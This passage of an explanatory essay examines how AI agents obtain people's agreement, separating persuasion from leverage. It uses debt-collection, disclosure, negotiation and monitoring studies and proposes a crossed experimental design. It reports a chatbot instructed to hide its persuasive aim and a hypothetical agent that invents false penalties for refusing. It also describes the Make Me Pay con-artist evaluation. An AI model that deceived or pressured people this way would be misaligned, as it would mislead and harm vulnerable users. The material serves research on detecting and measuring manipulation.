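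Human callers phoned each borrower 29% more often than the AI did, which explains part of the early gap. To compare the conversations alone, Choi and colleagues looked at the first call each borrower answered. On those calls, the AI's rate of obtaining a promise to pay was 21 percentage points lower than that of human callers.

This figure needs care because human callers counted promises to pay by the end of the next day, while the AI counted only promises to pay that same day. The different definitions do not fully explain it, however, because among borrowers who made a promise, those who had promised a person were 20 percentage points more likely to have paid by the end of the same day.

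Choi and colleagues think people may feel less bound by a promise to a machine. This would fit Sommers and Bohns's suggestion that people agree to requests partly because refusing a person is awkward. But the AI also handled conversation poorly. It sorted borrowers' answers into seven categories and replied from prepared scripts, and its calls were about half a minute shorter on average. Borrowers may have refused because the AI could not deal with their objections rather than because a machine was easier to refuse.

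The AI callers in this study date from about 2021. The company upgraded them several times by late 2022, but they remained less effective than people, and borrowers could easily tell that the voice was synthetic. The repayment gaps are therefore weak evidence of how well a current model would collect debts.

The borrowers were also agreeing to pay money they already owed. If Mara's lender had asked only for its $900, her agreement would have changed little. But its agent asked her to accept a new fee, an arbitration clause and access to her bank records, which she had no obligation to accept.

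### Telling people that the caller is an AI

AI callers sometimes do better than people. In *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations*, Fang, Chang and colleagues report two randomised experiments with a loan collection firm whose AI callers did not disclose that they were AI. They outperformed human collectors by 49% to 94% when the company had told them to show an emotion that suited the borrower, which meant being pleasant to those who were slightly late and stern with those who were repeatedly late. When the instructions didn't suit the borrower, the AI followed them anyway and did worse than people.

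Borrowers in the study by Choi and colleagues could hear that the voice was a machine's, which may partly explain why the results differ. But the companies also used different software and gave it different instructions, so comparing the two studies cannot isolate the effect of knowing one is talking to a machine.

Experiments that directly vary whether an AI discloses that it is an AI have produced a wide range of results. Choi and colleagues describe earlier research in which AI callers offered customers an attractive loan renewal. The AI callers did as well as proficient human callers when they didn't disclose that they were AI, but their success rate fell by 80% when they disclosed it at the start of the call.

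Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, found a much smaller effect among 11,000 drivers on a Chinese truck-sharing platform. Drivers were about 11% less likely to respond when the chatbot began by disclosing that it was a chatbot. Adding interjections and filler words to make it sound more human raised the response rate by 5.6% and drivers' stated willingness to accept an order by 10.1%. These additions helped even when the chatbot had disclosed its identity. A lender could therefore comply with a disclosure rule and still use a humanlike voice to regain some of the agreement lost through disclosure.

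Telling people that a chatbot is an AI seems not to make it less persuasive if they already know. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without any disclosure, and by 13.1 points with a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated. That difference is too small to matter. At least 98% of each group, including the one without a label, knew they had talked to an AI.

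A third group saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which told it which position to argue for, how to persuade people, and to hide the attempt. Support in this group rose by only 6.3 points, about half as much as in the others. They also wrote slightly more messages than the group without a label, so they had not avoided the persuasion by leaving early.

This disclosure worked much better than the "Sponsored" labels on the e-books. Readers of the instructions learned how the chatbot would try to influence them, while the book buyers learned only that it would promote certain titles. That may explain the difference, although changing an opinion about policy differs from choosing a book. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also did not test each part of the instructions separately. Much of the effect may have come from the line telling the chatbot to hide its goal, and an honest company's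 instructions would not include that line.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. That disclosure could help someone who might mistake a voice agent for a person. Mara would learn more from being told that the lender had instructed its agent to get late borrowers onto repayment plans. She might then read the message more sceptically, but knowing this would not change the consequences of refusing.

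### Newer agents in real companies

Field evidence on current AI comes from sales and hiring rather than debt collection. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a trial on 100 commercial websites between May and September 2026. Visitors could talk to Javo, a sales agent that introduced itself as an AI shopping assistant. On the 20 sites that also had human staff on live chat, 11.26% of visitors who engaged with Javo bought, booked or became a sales lead, compared with 11.20% of those who engaged with a person. Each conversation with Javo cost 1.8% as much as one with a person.

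Tannenbaum works for the company that makes Javo, which has an interest in the result. The comparison also covers only visitors who chose to chat, and those willing to talk to an AI may differ from those willing to talk to a person. Even so, the trial suggests that an AI can sell as well as people do without hiding what it is, at least when customers start or accept the conversation themselves.

Current voice agents also seem to handle complicated conversations better than the AI debt collectors of 2021. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) studied AI agents that interviewed job applicants. The agents followed a more consistent structure than human interviewers while still responding to each applicant, and the applicants they interviewed were 12% more likely to receive a job offer. The experiment did not measure whether applicants agreed to anything. But if the earlier callers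 failed mainly because they could not answer borrowers' objections, a current agent would probably collect considerably more.

### Stronger and weaker negotiators

People may also have AI agents bargain for them. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let AI agents buy and sell belongings for them. The company's model, Claude, first interviewed each employee about what they wanted to trade and at what price. Each agent then had $100 to spend and bargained with the others on the company's messaging system without consulting the employee it represented.

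Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller, weaker model. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and after its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, the employees met to exchange the goods.

Employees offered the same belongings in every market, so Anthropic could compare the prices each model negotiated. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Prices averaged about $20, so each difference was about an eighth of the average price. The gap was sometimes much larger. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

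The agents chose whom to deal with, so some of this advantage may have come from finding better trading partners rather than bargaining better. People who had Opus also completed about two more deals each than those who had Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference once Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices.

The employees did not seem to notice which model had served them better. They rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 meaning fair. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06.

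An average near 4 could include some unfair deals, since a 2 and a 6 also average 4. But people's satisfaction with their deals did not differ significantly either. Anthropic also asked people to rank their overall results from the four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus results higher and 11 the Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. An ordinary customer would find it even harder to spot a weak negotiator, because she would never see what another agent could have got for her.

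The experiment comes close to isolating bargaining skill. Everyone started with the same budget, and Anthropic assigned the models at random in the mixed markets. An employee whose agent didn't sell a bike kept it, and no agent had power over the other agents' owners.

Suppose Mara had her own agent to negotiate with the lender's. If a stronger model improved the $180 fee by an eighth, as it did the prices in Project Deal, she would save about $22. With five more days, she could borrow from the credit union instead and save $60. Mara could easily gain more from a better fallback than from a better negotiator, though loan fees may not behave like the prices of second-hand goods.

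### Nobody varied the cost of refusing

None of these four studies randomly varied how much people would lose if they refused. In their subscription experiments, Luguri and Strahilevitz varied how long it took to refuse, but not what people lost afterwards.

| Study | What differed between groups | What stayed roughly the same | What refusing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | How the software promoted sponsored books | The catalogue and the free book | Nothing |
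| Akbulut and colleagues | Information cards or a model with one of two sets of instructions | The options and the bonus | Nothing |
| Choi and colleagues | AI or human callers | The debts, late fees and credit reporting | Late fees and possible credit damage, whoever called |
| Anthropic | Stronger or weaker AI negotiators | The goods and the budgets | One missed trade |

This makes it risky to apply the results to someone in Mara's position. Suppose that, when refusing is free, a persuasive agent raises acceptance of a repayment plan from 20% to 50%. If refusing costs $300, perhaps 85% of borrowers would accept the plan even after a plain message, and the agent could add at most 15 points. If refusing costs $50, worried borrowers might be easier to persuade than people with nothing at stake, and the agent might add 40 points. The experiments can't show which of these cases is more realistic.

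The closest evidence comes from a change in the Chinese lender's rules. Each borrower had named two emergency contacts, usually parents or colleagues, whom the company sometimes called about an unpaid debt. Borrowers who refused to pay therefore risked embarrassment in front of their family or at work. Before April 2022, human callers used this tactic much more than the AI did. By the fourth day after a missed payment, the share of calls that went to emergency contacts was 19 percentage points higher for human callers than for the AI.

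The company then stopped all such calls before the fifth day. After the change, the gap between AI and human collections over the first four days fell from 13.3 points to 9.4. Choi and colleagues conclude that calls to contacts explained some of the human callers' advantage, but that people still collected more than the AI without them.

Up to 4 points of what looked like persuasive skill may therefore have been leverage. The estimate is uncertain because the company changed the rule for all borrowers at once and introduced new versions of its AI during 2022. Borrowers who fell behind after April may also have differed from those who fell behind earlier.

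## Designing an evaluation that separates persuasion from leverage

The change in the Chinese lender's rules gave only a rough estimate of leverage. An experimenter can get a better one by randomly assigning who makes a request and what people lose by refusing. Some people receive the request on a plain form and others from an AI agent in conversation. In each group, half the people lose nothing by refusing and the rest lose something of value. Researchers call this a crossed design because it tests every combination of the two factors.

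The design combines elements of earlier studies, but none of the studies covered so far used all of them with an AI agent. Akbulut and colleagues compared information cards with an AI conversation when refusing was free. Choi and colleagues compared AI and human callers when refusing was costly. *Testing Enforcement Strategies in the Field* (Fellner, Sausgruber and Traxler, 2013) crossed a threat with different kinds of persuasion in letters. The e-book experiment tested whether people stood by a choice once they knew how a chatbot had influenced it.

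### Running the test

Suppose researchers want to test an AI agent that asks people to share a month of their bank transactions with a lender. They could proceed as follows:

1. Fix the request, so that everyone is deciding about the same data, purpose and period.
2. Set up four groups by crossing the asker (form or AI agent) with the cost of refusing. Every participant starts with a $5 bonus. In two of the groups, anyone who refuses loses $3 of it.
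3. Assign people to the groups at random.
4. Record who agrees, and count everyone assigned, including people who quit halfway.
5. Ask people how free they felt to refuse and what they thought would happen if they did.
6. After a week, let everyone change their answer without losing any money.

Participants must own the bonus before the request arrives. If the researchers instead promised everyone $2 and another $3 for agreeing, people would leave with the same amounts, but the researchers would be paying for consent rather than penalising refusal. The researchers should also announce the penalty themselves, in the same words to both groups that face it, so that the agent cannot make it sound worse than the form does.

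The evaluation has to make a real request, because people predict their own behaviour badly. In *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent*, telling people they could refuse raised the share who predicted they would hand over their phones from 12% to 30%, but slightly lowered the share who actually did. Neither change was statistically significant, but a survey of predictions would have been badly wrong about how many people comply, and perhaps about the direction of the effect.

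A consent test needs to count everyone who starts a conversation, because people who finish may differ from those who leave. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) reports that players who reached a two-person agreement kept an average of 5.37 points when their partner was labeled "AI" and 5.26 when their partner was labeled "Human", a difference that could be due to chance. These figures cover only completed deals, so they cannot show what a player would have earned with a different partner. A consent test that ignored people who quit would have a similar limitation, since a pushy agent may drive away the people most likely to refuse.

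To measure perceived freedom, the researchers can reuse the questions from the phone experiments, which asked how easy it was to say no and how awkward, comfortable, pressured and free people felt. They can instead use the MacArthur Perceived Coercion Scale, which is used in mental health care research. *Working alliance, interpersonal trust and perceived coercion in mental health review hearings* describes its five items as freedom, choice, initiative, control and influence, each rated from 1 to 7. Neither set of questions can replace the comparison of agreement rates, because mild dark patterns in the subscription experiment more than doubled acceptance while barely changing how free people felt.

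People must be able to reconsider without the penalty, because someone who would still lose $3 by cancelling is under the same pressure as before. People who refused should also be able to switch to yes, which shows how many people change their minds anyway. Everyone should have to choose again, since some people who regret agreeing never get round to cancelling.

### A worked example

Suppose the experiment produces these invented agreement rates.

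| | Refusing is free | Refusing costs $3 | Added by the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain form | 20% | 55% | 35 points |
| AI agent | 35% | 75% | 40 points |
| Added by the AI | 15 points | 20 points | |

Persuasion raises agreement by 15 points when refusing has no penalty, and leverage raises it by 35 points when people get the form. The two effects sum to 50 points, but agreement rises by 55 when both are present. The other 5 points are the interaction, meaning the agent has a bigger effect when refusing has a penalty.

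An assessor who wants to divide all 55 points between the AI and the cost can use the Shapley split. She adds the two factors in both possible orders and averages what each contributes. If the AI comes first, it adds 15 points and the cost then adds 40. If the cost comes first, it adds 35 points and the AI then adds 20. On average, the AI contributes 17.5 points and the cost 37.5.

The Shapley split shares the interaction equally only by convention, so the assessor should also publish all four rates. A lender that chose both the agent and the penalty is responsible for all 55 points, however the split divides them.

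Without the two middle groups, an evaluator can easily overestimate the AI's effect. For example, a lender that asks for agreement on a form, with no penalty for refusing, might get it from 20% of customers. If the lender then introduces an AI agent and a penalty for refusing in the same month, agreement might rise to 75%. The agent's vendor could advertise a 55-point improvement, although the penalty produced more than two thirds of it. A regulator who made the same mistake might order the lender to tone down the agent's language but leave the penalty in place.

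The answers a week later add information that the first answers cannot give.

| Group | Agreed at first | Agreed a week later, with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Form, refusing free | 20% | 18% |
| AI agent, refusing free | 35% | 28% |
| Form, refusing costly | 55% | 22% |
| AI agent, refusing costly | 75% | 30% |

In these invented results, the penalty had added 35 points to the agreement rate with the form, but only 4 remain, because most people who agreed to avoid the penalty withdrew once it was safe. The AI had added 15 points when refusing carried no penalty, and 10 of those remain. This may mean that the AI gave people good reasons, or that they still believe something false, so the researchers should correct any false statements before they offer the choice again.

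### How many people the test needs

With 500 people in each group, the 15-point effect of persuasion has a 95% margin of error of about 5.5 points, and so does the 35-point effect of leverage. The interaction is much less certain because it combines the random error in all four rates. For a group with agreement rate p, that error depends on p(1 − p), so the interaction's margin is:

1.96 × √[(0.16 + 0.2275 + 0.2475 + 0.1875) / 500] ≈ 0.08, or 8 points.

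An estimate of 5 points could therefore reflect a true interaction anywhere from about −3 to 13. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true interaction of 5 points, at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need this many people in each group:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.8225 / 0.05² ≈ 2,600.

That is about 10,400 people in all, and the bonuses alone could cost $52,000. A team that can afford only 2,000 people can still measure the Shapley averages to within about 4 points. But it should not report that the two factors work independently just because it failed to find an interaction.

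### Letters to Austrian households

An experiment by Fellner and colleagues in Austria is the closest precedent. Households there that owned a television or radio had to pay an annual fee, which was between €206 and €263 in 2005. The researchers and the agency that collected the fee sent letters to people suspected of not paying. They randomly assigned people to six versions of the letter, about 8,000 to each.

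The standard letter asked the recipient to explain within 14 days why they were not paying. Some versions added that 94% of households had registered, and others that evaders harm honest households. Half the letters also threatened that anyone who did not reply would hear from a member of staff in person, and that those who refused to give information or seemed to be lying might face legal consequences and "considerable costs".

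| Registered within 50 days | Standard letter | With social information | With moral appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 8.62% | 8.23% | 8.19% |
| Threat | 9.67% | 9.70% | 9.32% |

The threat added between 1.1 and 1.5 points in each column. The moral appeal and the social information had no significant effect, with or without the threat. The threat added 1.05 points to the standard letter and 1.13 to the moral appeal, so the interaction between threat and moral appeal was less than a tenth of a point. But the interaction's margin of error was about 1.4 points, even with thousands of letters in each group.

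The agency treated people the same whichever letter they got, so the experiment varied how much leverage people thought the agency had, not how much it actually had. A separate survey found that the threat raised people's estimate of the risk of detection. In the experiment, the threat strongly affected evaders who faced potentially severe penalties and had no effect on people with no penalty to fear.

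Receiving a letter affected registration far more than the letter's wording did. Within 50 days, 0.8% of people who got no letter registered, compared with 7.7% of those who got one. The letter made registering easier and may have reminded people of the fee, but people also learned from it that the agency suspected them. Researchers who test an AI agent that offers repayment plans should likewise include a group that nobody contacts, because some borrowers would ask for a plan on their own.

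Half a year later, 2.96% of people who registered after a threat had cancelled, compared with 1.63% of those who registered without one. This is consistent with threats producing more reluctant agreement. The difference probably understates the reluctance, because people who cancelled and kept watching television could still be fined.

These results are weak evidence about AI persuasion. The persuasion consisted of a few sentences, addressed to people who had already ignored the fee and mostly knew they were supposed to pay. An agent that can answer objections might have done better.

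### Choosing what to vary

Researchers could vary the institution's name, the participant's fallback option or the deadline instead of a bonus, but each of these can change more than what the participant loses by refusing.

An institution's name can raise compliance through trust or respect, without any leverage, as Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments show. In these experiments, which he began at Yale University in 1961, an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks, rising to 450 volts. The experimenter had no power to punish anyone who stopped. According to *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes* (2026), 65% of participants continued to 450 volts in the original study, about 47% did when Milgram moved it to a run-down office, and about 20% did when the experimenter left the room.

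If more people share their data with "your bank" than with an unknown start-up, researchers can't tell whether people trusted the bank more or feared it more. The researchers should either keep the name the same while varying the penalty, or treat the name as a third factor, which doubles the number of groups to eight if they use two names.

Negotiation researchers call a person's fallback her BATNA ("best alternative to a negotiated agreement"). *PieArena* (2026) defines it as the most a party can get outside the negotiation, and counts a deal as mutually beneficial only if it beats both sides' BATNAs. Mara's plan beats her BATNA only if she has no time to use the credit union.

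Researchers can vary people's fallback options without harming anyone by giving half the participants a better alternative than they would otherwise have. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) describes six negotiations over a house with different fallback options (BATNAs) and time pressures, but AI models negotiated on both sides. A similar experiment with people would show how much need affects agreement, whoever caused the need. To measure the institution's own leverage, researchers have to vary what the institution does after a refusal.

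A deadline limits the time people have to think, and it can also remove their fallback, as it did for Mara. An experiment could separate these effects by giving everyone the same ten minutes to answer but letting only half of them use the fallback afterwards. If the two groups agree at different rates, the lost fallback explains the difference, because both had the same time to think.

### Pressure that people imagine

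People may feel pressure even in the groups where refusing has no penalty. In the phone experiments, 60% of the people who were told nothing about the consequences of refusing were unsure whether they could refuse and still take part for full pay. Among those who were told that refusing was safe, 19% were still unsure or thought they had to comply. *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent* also cites interviews in which motorists said they agreed to a police search because they expected to be searched regardless. Some motorists who refused were searched anyway.

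Imagined penalties make real leverage look smaller than it is. Suppose one in five people in the group that gets the form and can refuse freely wrongly fears losing $3, and 55% of them agree, the same rate as in the group that really faces the penalty. They account for 11 percentage points of their group's 20% agreement rate. The other 9 points come from the remaining four fifths, so only about 11% of them agree. For people who understand their position, the penalty therefore adds about 44 points, not 35.

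A short quiz before the request can reduce this problem. Researchers can ask participants what happens to people who refuse, correct any wrong answers, and only then assign participants to a form or an agent. They should repeat the quiz after the request but keep participants who now answer incorrectly, because the agent may have caused the mistake and excluding them would hide that.

The quiz may work less well when the institution already has power over the participants. *Revisiting the psychometric properties of the McArthur admission experience survey* cites earlier research suggesting that power dynamics between psychiatric patients and their carers may shape perceived coercion more than coercive acts do. If an employer tests a consent request on its own staff, none of them may believe they can refuse without consequences, whatever they are told. An outside researcher who never tells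 the employer who refused would get more credible results.

### When the AI invents a penalty

An agent can spoil the comparison by falsely telling people that they will lose something if they refuse. If they agree for that reason, they are responding to imagined leverage, but the experiment counts their agreement as evidence of persuasive skill.

Suppose the agent falsely tells a random fifth of the people who could refuse freely that refusing would cost them $3, and 75% of them agree, as in the group that really faces the penalty. They account for 15 points of the group's 35% agreement rate. The other four fifths account for the remaining 20 points, so 25% of them agree. With the form, 20% agreed, so without lying about penalties, the agent would have raised agreement by 5 points instead of 15.

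A real agent would probably not lie at random. It might invent a penalty only after someone hesitated, so researchers can't just delete the conversations that contain a lie and analyse the rest. They need another randomly assigned group, in which software blocks the agent from mentioning the consequences of refusing and a fixed notice states them instead. Comparing the unrestricted and restricted agents shows how much of the effect depends on what the agent says about those consequences. The agent might also describe a real $3 penalty as $5, so researchers should include the restricted agent in the conditions where refusing carries a real penalty as well.

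They should still read the transcripts to check whether the claims were true. An AI judge can help. Akbulut and colleagues used one and checked its accuracy against 5,401 crowd-worker annotations and some expert annotations. They had validated it only on policy conversations, so they did not apply it to investing or health. A lender would need to validate its own judge and add a category for statements about refusal. It could check those statements against its real rules.

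### Tests on simulated people

AI developers often test persuasion on other AI models because it is much cheaper than recruiting people. In Inspect's *Make Me Pay*, a version of an OpenAI test, one model plays a con artist and another, the "mark", has $100 and can give some of it away. By default the test runs 20 conversations of up to 15 turns and records how often the mark pays and how much. The mark can be cautious, on guard against deception, or eager to give its money away.

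Kowatek's *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 is better at convincing other AIs to give it money* reports that GPT-4.5, at its launch in February 2025, was far better than OpenAI's other models at talking another model into giving it imaginary money. But the test has no plain request for comparison and no stated consequence for refusing, so it can't separate persuasion from leverage, even between models. Changing the target model's attitude, which affects how willing it is to give, doesn't change what happens if it refuses. With 20 conversations, a 50% success rate also has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

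Researchers could turn the test into an inexpensive version of the crossed design by adding a plain written request and a penalty for marks that refuse. This would help them find confusing instructions before recruiting anyone, but it would not give reliable estimates for people, because results from models can be too high or too low.

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) shows that a simulated target can make persuasion look harder than it is. When persuaders had to infer the target's state of mind, both OpenAI's o3 and human persuaders succeeded significantly more often with people than with a rational bot. People could volunteer information and were more cooperative.

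Other simulations make effects look too large. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison covering 156 published experiments. Depending on the model, simulated participants reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they tended to exaggerate effect sizes and produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people.

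One reason for the errors may be that models update their beliefs more rationally than people do. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested models as judges of historical criminal trials and found that the larger ones came fairly close to Bayesian updating, the mathematically correct way to revise a belief on new evidence. The researchers then gave models formulas for common ways people depart from it. In one formula, a person's new belief is a weighted average of the old belief and the correct new one.

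Suppose Mara initially believes she has a 20% chance of credit damage, and the agent gives her evidence that should raise her estimate to 80%. If she gives her old belief three quarters of the weight, her new estimate is 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 80% = 35%. The plan is worth taking tonight only if the chance is above 40%, so she refuses, while a perfectly rational simulated borrower accepts. Large models could follow such formulas when prompted, but small ones needed extra training. Researchers would still have to study real borrowers to learn which formula fits them.

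Hullman and colleagues recommend statistical calibration for studies that aim to confirm a hypothesis. Researchers run the experiment on some real people, have a model predict the same people's answers, and use the gap to correct a larger simulated sample. If the model predicts that 58% of a human sample will agree and only 50% do, the simplest correction subtracts 8 percentage points from its other predictions for that group. This could reduce the large number of people needed to estimate the interaction. The reduction depends on how well the model predicts individuals' answers, and may be very small if it predicts them poorly.

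### Real pressure without real harm

The crossed design cannot ethically reproduce what Mara faced. Akbulut and colleagues state that causing people real harm in an experiment is not defensible, and they used small bonuses, such as $3 for American participants in the policy study. Researchers could test penalties of $1, $3 and $6 to see how quickly agreement rises, but they would be guessing if they extrapolated to $300. People who would not mind losing $3 might agree to almost anything to protect their credit record.

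It is safer to guarantee all participants fair pay for their time and put only an extra bonus at risk than to raise the stakes until they hurt. Painful stakes would put the most pressure on participants who badly need the money, so the most realistic results would come from treating the poorest people worst.

Milgram's studies are a warning about deception as well as distress. His participants believed they were hurting someone. According to *Human participants in AI research* (2023), he repeatedly insisted he had debriefed them all, but his records show that he did not tell some of them the victim was unharmed, partly to keep later participants from finding out. Akbulut and colleagues ended their experiments with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to check that people had understood the debriefing. An experiment with an agent that invents penalties needs a debriefing at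 least as thorough.

Simulation is another way to avoid such harm. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), 75 of 100 simulated participants obeyed to the end of Milgram's experiment, compared with 26 of 40 people in his original. The rates are similar, but the model's training data may have included descriptions of the original, so the researchers also tested a new scenario. Most consent requests have no comparable human results, so nobody can check whether a simulation of them is accurate.

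A lender can study the effect of real stakes more safely by removing a penalty than by adding one. Suppose it lawfully sends every account to collections once it is two weeks late. It could choose half its late borrowers at random, promise to wait another month whatever they answer, and treat the rest as usual. Within each half, some borrowers would be offered the plan on a form and others by the AI agent. Nobody would face a harsher penalty than under the normal policy, and the results would apply to people with real debts.

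The lender would still need independent ethical review, because it profits from whatever it learns about getting people to agree. It should not use a penalty it has no right to impose, even in the group it treats "as usual". Reviewers would also have to decide whether borrowers should know about the experiment. The Austrian households did not know about theirs, and telling borrowers could change how they respond.

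If a lender won't randomise the penalty, researchers may be able to use regression discontinuity, as Choi and colleagues did at the 300-yuan cutoff. For example, if a lender waits a month for debts below $500 and two weeks for larger ones, researchers can compare agreement just below and above $500, provided nothing else changes there.

Companies can also vary the agent while keeping the penalty the same. When the Chinese lender upgraded its AI callers, it randomly assigned cases to the old and new versions in the same month. Choi and colleagues found that the largest improvement, between August and October 2021, raised collections over the first five days by 3 percentage points. Late fees and credit reporting were the same for both versions, so the difference comes from the software. Many companies already compare new versions this way, and could also measure how free people felt and how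 many later cancelled.

### Why a low persuasion score does not clear a deployment

An institution with enough leverage does not need a persuasive agent. Suppose a second lender runs the crossed test and gets these invented results.

| | Refusing is free | Refusing is costly |
|---|---|---|
| Plain form | 20% | 85% |
| AI agent | 22% | 88% |

The AI agent contributes 2.5 points in the Shapley split, so someone reporting on the agent alone might call it harmless. What people would lose by refusing contributes 65.5 points. Of every 100 people, 88 say yes to the agent. If everyone who would agree freely also agrees under pressure, 66 of those 88 say yes only because of what they would lose by refusing.

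A high leverage figure means that most of the agreements depend on the consequence of refusing, so an assessor should find out who set that consequence and why. The figure does not prove that the institution did anything wrong, because the consequence may be lawful and fair.

A small average effect of leverage can hide serious effects on some people. If an agent raises agreement by 30 points among the tenth of customers who are most anxious about debt and has no effect on anyone else, the average effect is 3 points. With 500 people in each group, the test would probably not detect even that average effect, and each group would include only about 50 of the most anxious customers. A lender that expects to contact such people should recruit more of them for the test and report their results separately.

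A low score in one setting also does not carry over to another. Akbulut and colleagues' model did much better on investing than on health, and they advise testing a model in the high-stakes settings where people will use it. A model that did badly at selling food supplements could still be good at selling repayment plans.

Google DeepMind developed these methods partly for the safety documents it published with Gemini 3 Pro. A developer can test how persuasive its model is, but it usually can't measure leverage, because it does not control what each customer does to people who refuse. A budgeting app and a debt collector could install the same model, with the same persuasion score, but only the collector could send Mara's account to collections that night. The collector therefore has to run the part of the test that involves consequences for refusing itself, or give an independent assessor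 the records to do it.

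## Asking so that people can refuse, and repairing agreements that fail

A debt collector that runs the crossed test may find that most borrowers agree because of what would happen if they refused. It can then give borrowers better information, change what happens to those who refuse, or do both. Better information corrects false beliefs about refusing, but it can't help a borrower who already knows that refusing would hurt her.

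### Saying who is asking and what follows from a no

The agent should begin by naming the institution, saying that it is an AI and explaining what the institution wants. This stops people from mistaking a seller for an adviser, as Mara might have done inside a budgeting app. A label alone does little. For example, "Sponsored" labels barely affected which e-books people chose. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr halved a chatbot's effect on opinions by showing people its instructions, so Mara's lender should disclose that it has told the agent to get late borrowers onto repayment plans.

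The agent should then state truthfully what could happen if the person refuses, when it would happen, and how likely it is. This prevents bluffs and exaggerations, and corrects people who imagine penalties that don't exist. The lender's account system should supply the wording, so that the model cannot generate its own version. But the phone experiments suggest that such a statement may not change many decisions, even if people believe it. If refusing really does have bad consequences, an accurate statement might even increase agreement by confirming them.

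The table shows what Mara would expect to lose by refusing the $180 plan under three versions of the message.

| What the lender really does | Original message | True message, answer due tonight | True message, five more days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends every account to collections at two weeks | $300 | $300 | $120 |
| Moved her date forward to hurry her | $300 | $300 | $120 |
| Is bluffing about tonight | $300 | $120 | $120 |

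Learning the truth helps Mara only in the case of the bluff. In the other two cases she already believed it, so she needs time to reach the credit union.

### Making it cheaper to refuse

Removing an artificial deadline restores the alternatives it cut off. A lender that lawfully sends every account to collections at two weeks can keep those alternatives open by making its offer a week earlier, since the credit union needs only five days. Removing a deadline should matter most when missing it harms people, which it did not do in the subscription experiment.

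The lender should ask for Mara's bank transactions separately, so that she no longer loses the plan if she refuses to share them. Refusing must also be as easy as agreeing, since people rejected cookies less often when "reject all" took an extra click.

Being able to reach a human helps when the agent is wrong or cannot deal with the problem. Ben, the Seattle man whom a collection agent pursued over a settled debt, cleared it up only once he reached a person. That person needs the authority to correct the record and pause collections, since someone who can only repeat the agent's script doesn't make refusing any easier. But people often find it harder to refuse a person than a written message, and the Chinese lender's human callers collected more than its AI did. The agent should offer a human to anyone who wants one, but it shouldn't transfer people simply because they said no.

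A cooling-off period helps people who agreed in haste, and some of the e-book readers and Austrian households changed their minds later. But a right to cancel helps only people who remember to use it, so the lender should ask Mara again after a few days and charge no fee until she confirms. It should also promise not to send her account to collections for at least a week after she cancels, because otherwise cancelling would be as dangerous as refusing was.

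Independent advice can correct misunderstandings and misplaced trust. The evidence for this is mainly legal, since English courts treat such advice as a sign that someone made up her own mind. The adviser must be available before the deadline and must not profit if the person agrees. An adviser who finds Mara a cheaper loan that she can get in time makes it easier for her to refuse. If no such loan exists and collections really do start tonight, the adviser can only confirm that she has little choice.

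### A dog that barks at manipulation

Software can also warn people during a conversation. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) tested an animated dog that sits beside a chat window. A separate AI model checks each of the chatbot's replies for dark patterns, and the dog barks when the model finds one.

The researchers asked 150 people in the United States to plan a trip to Paris with a chatbot and then research a work presentation. They scripted ten of the chatbot's 28 replies to be manipulative. In one, the chatbot praised a real hotel that was rated lower and cost more than the alternative. In others, it flattered the participant or claimed to remember the smell of bread. After each of these replies, participants could follow the chatbot's suggestion or not. The researchers randomly assigned 30 people to each of five groups.

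| Group | What happened | Followed the manipulative suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No briefing or warnings | 71.7% |
| Briefing | Participants read about five kinds of dark pattern beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing with exercise | They also wrote an example of one | 59.3% |
| Warning | The dog barked and showed a prompt that they could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning with reply | The dog barked, and they had to write a response before continuing | 63.0% |

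Only the warning that people could dismiss did significantly better than no help. Half the control group chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of the group that had this warning. The researchers had expected the written reply to strengthen the effect, but it did not, though the difference between the two kinds of warning could be due to chance.

The dog did not make people noticeably better at recognising manipulation. Participants could flag any suspicious message, but 80% flagged none of the scripted ones, and the groups did not differ significantly. Flagging was the planned main outcome, so the encouraging result comes from a secondary outcome. The study also leaves unclear why the warnings worked. The dog barked at roughly four harmless replies per person, which may have made people warier of everything the chatbot suggested. A comparison group with a dog that barked at random would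 have tested this.

Nobody in the study had to pay for or sleep in the hotel they chose, and they lost nothing by ignoring the chatbot. A similar tool might warn Mara that the lender's agent was describing its plan too favorably. But it reads only the conversation, so it could not check her collection date in the lender's records or change it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also warn that such a monitor is a second layer of persuasion. They want independent auditors to check it, and they want it to run on the user's own device so that no other company collects the conversations.

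### What AI developers allow institutions to do

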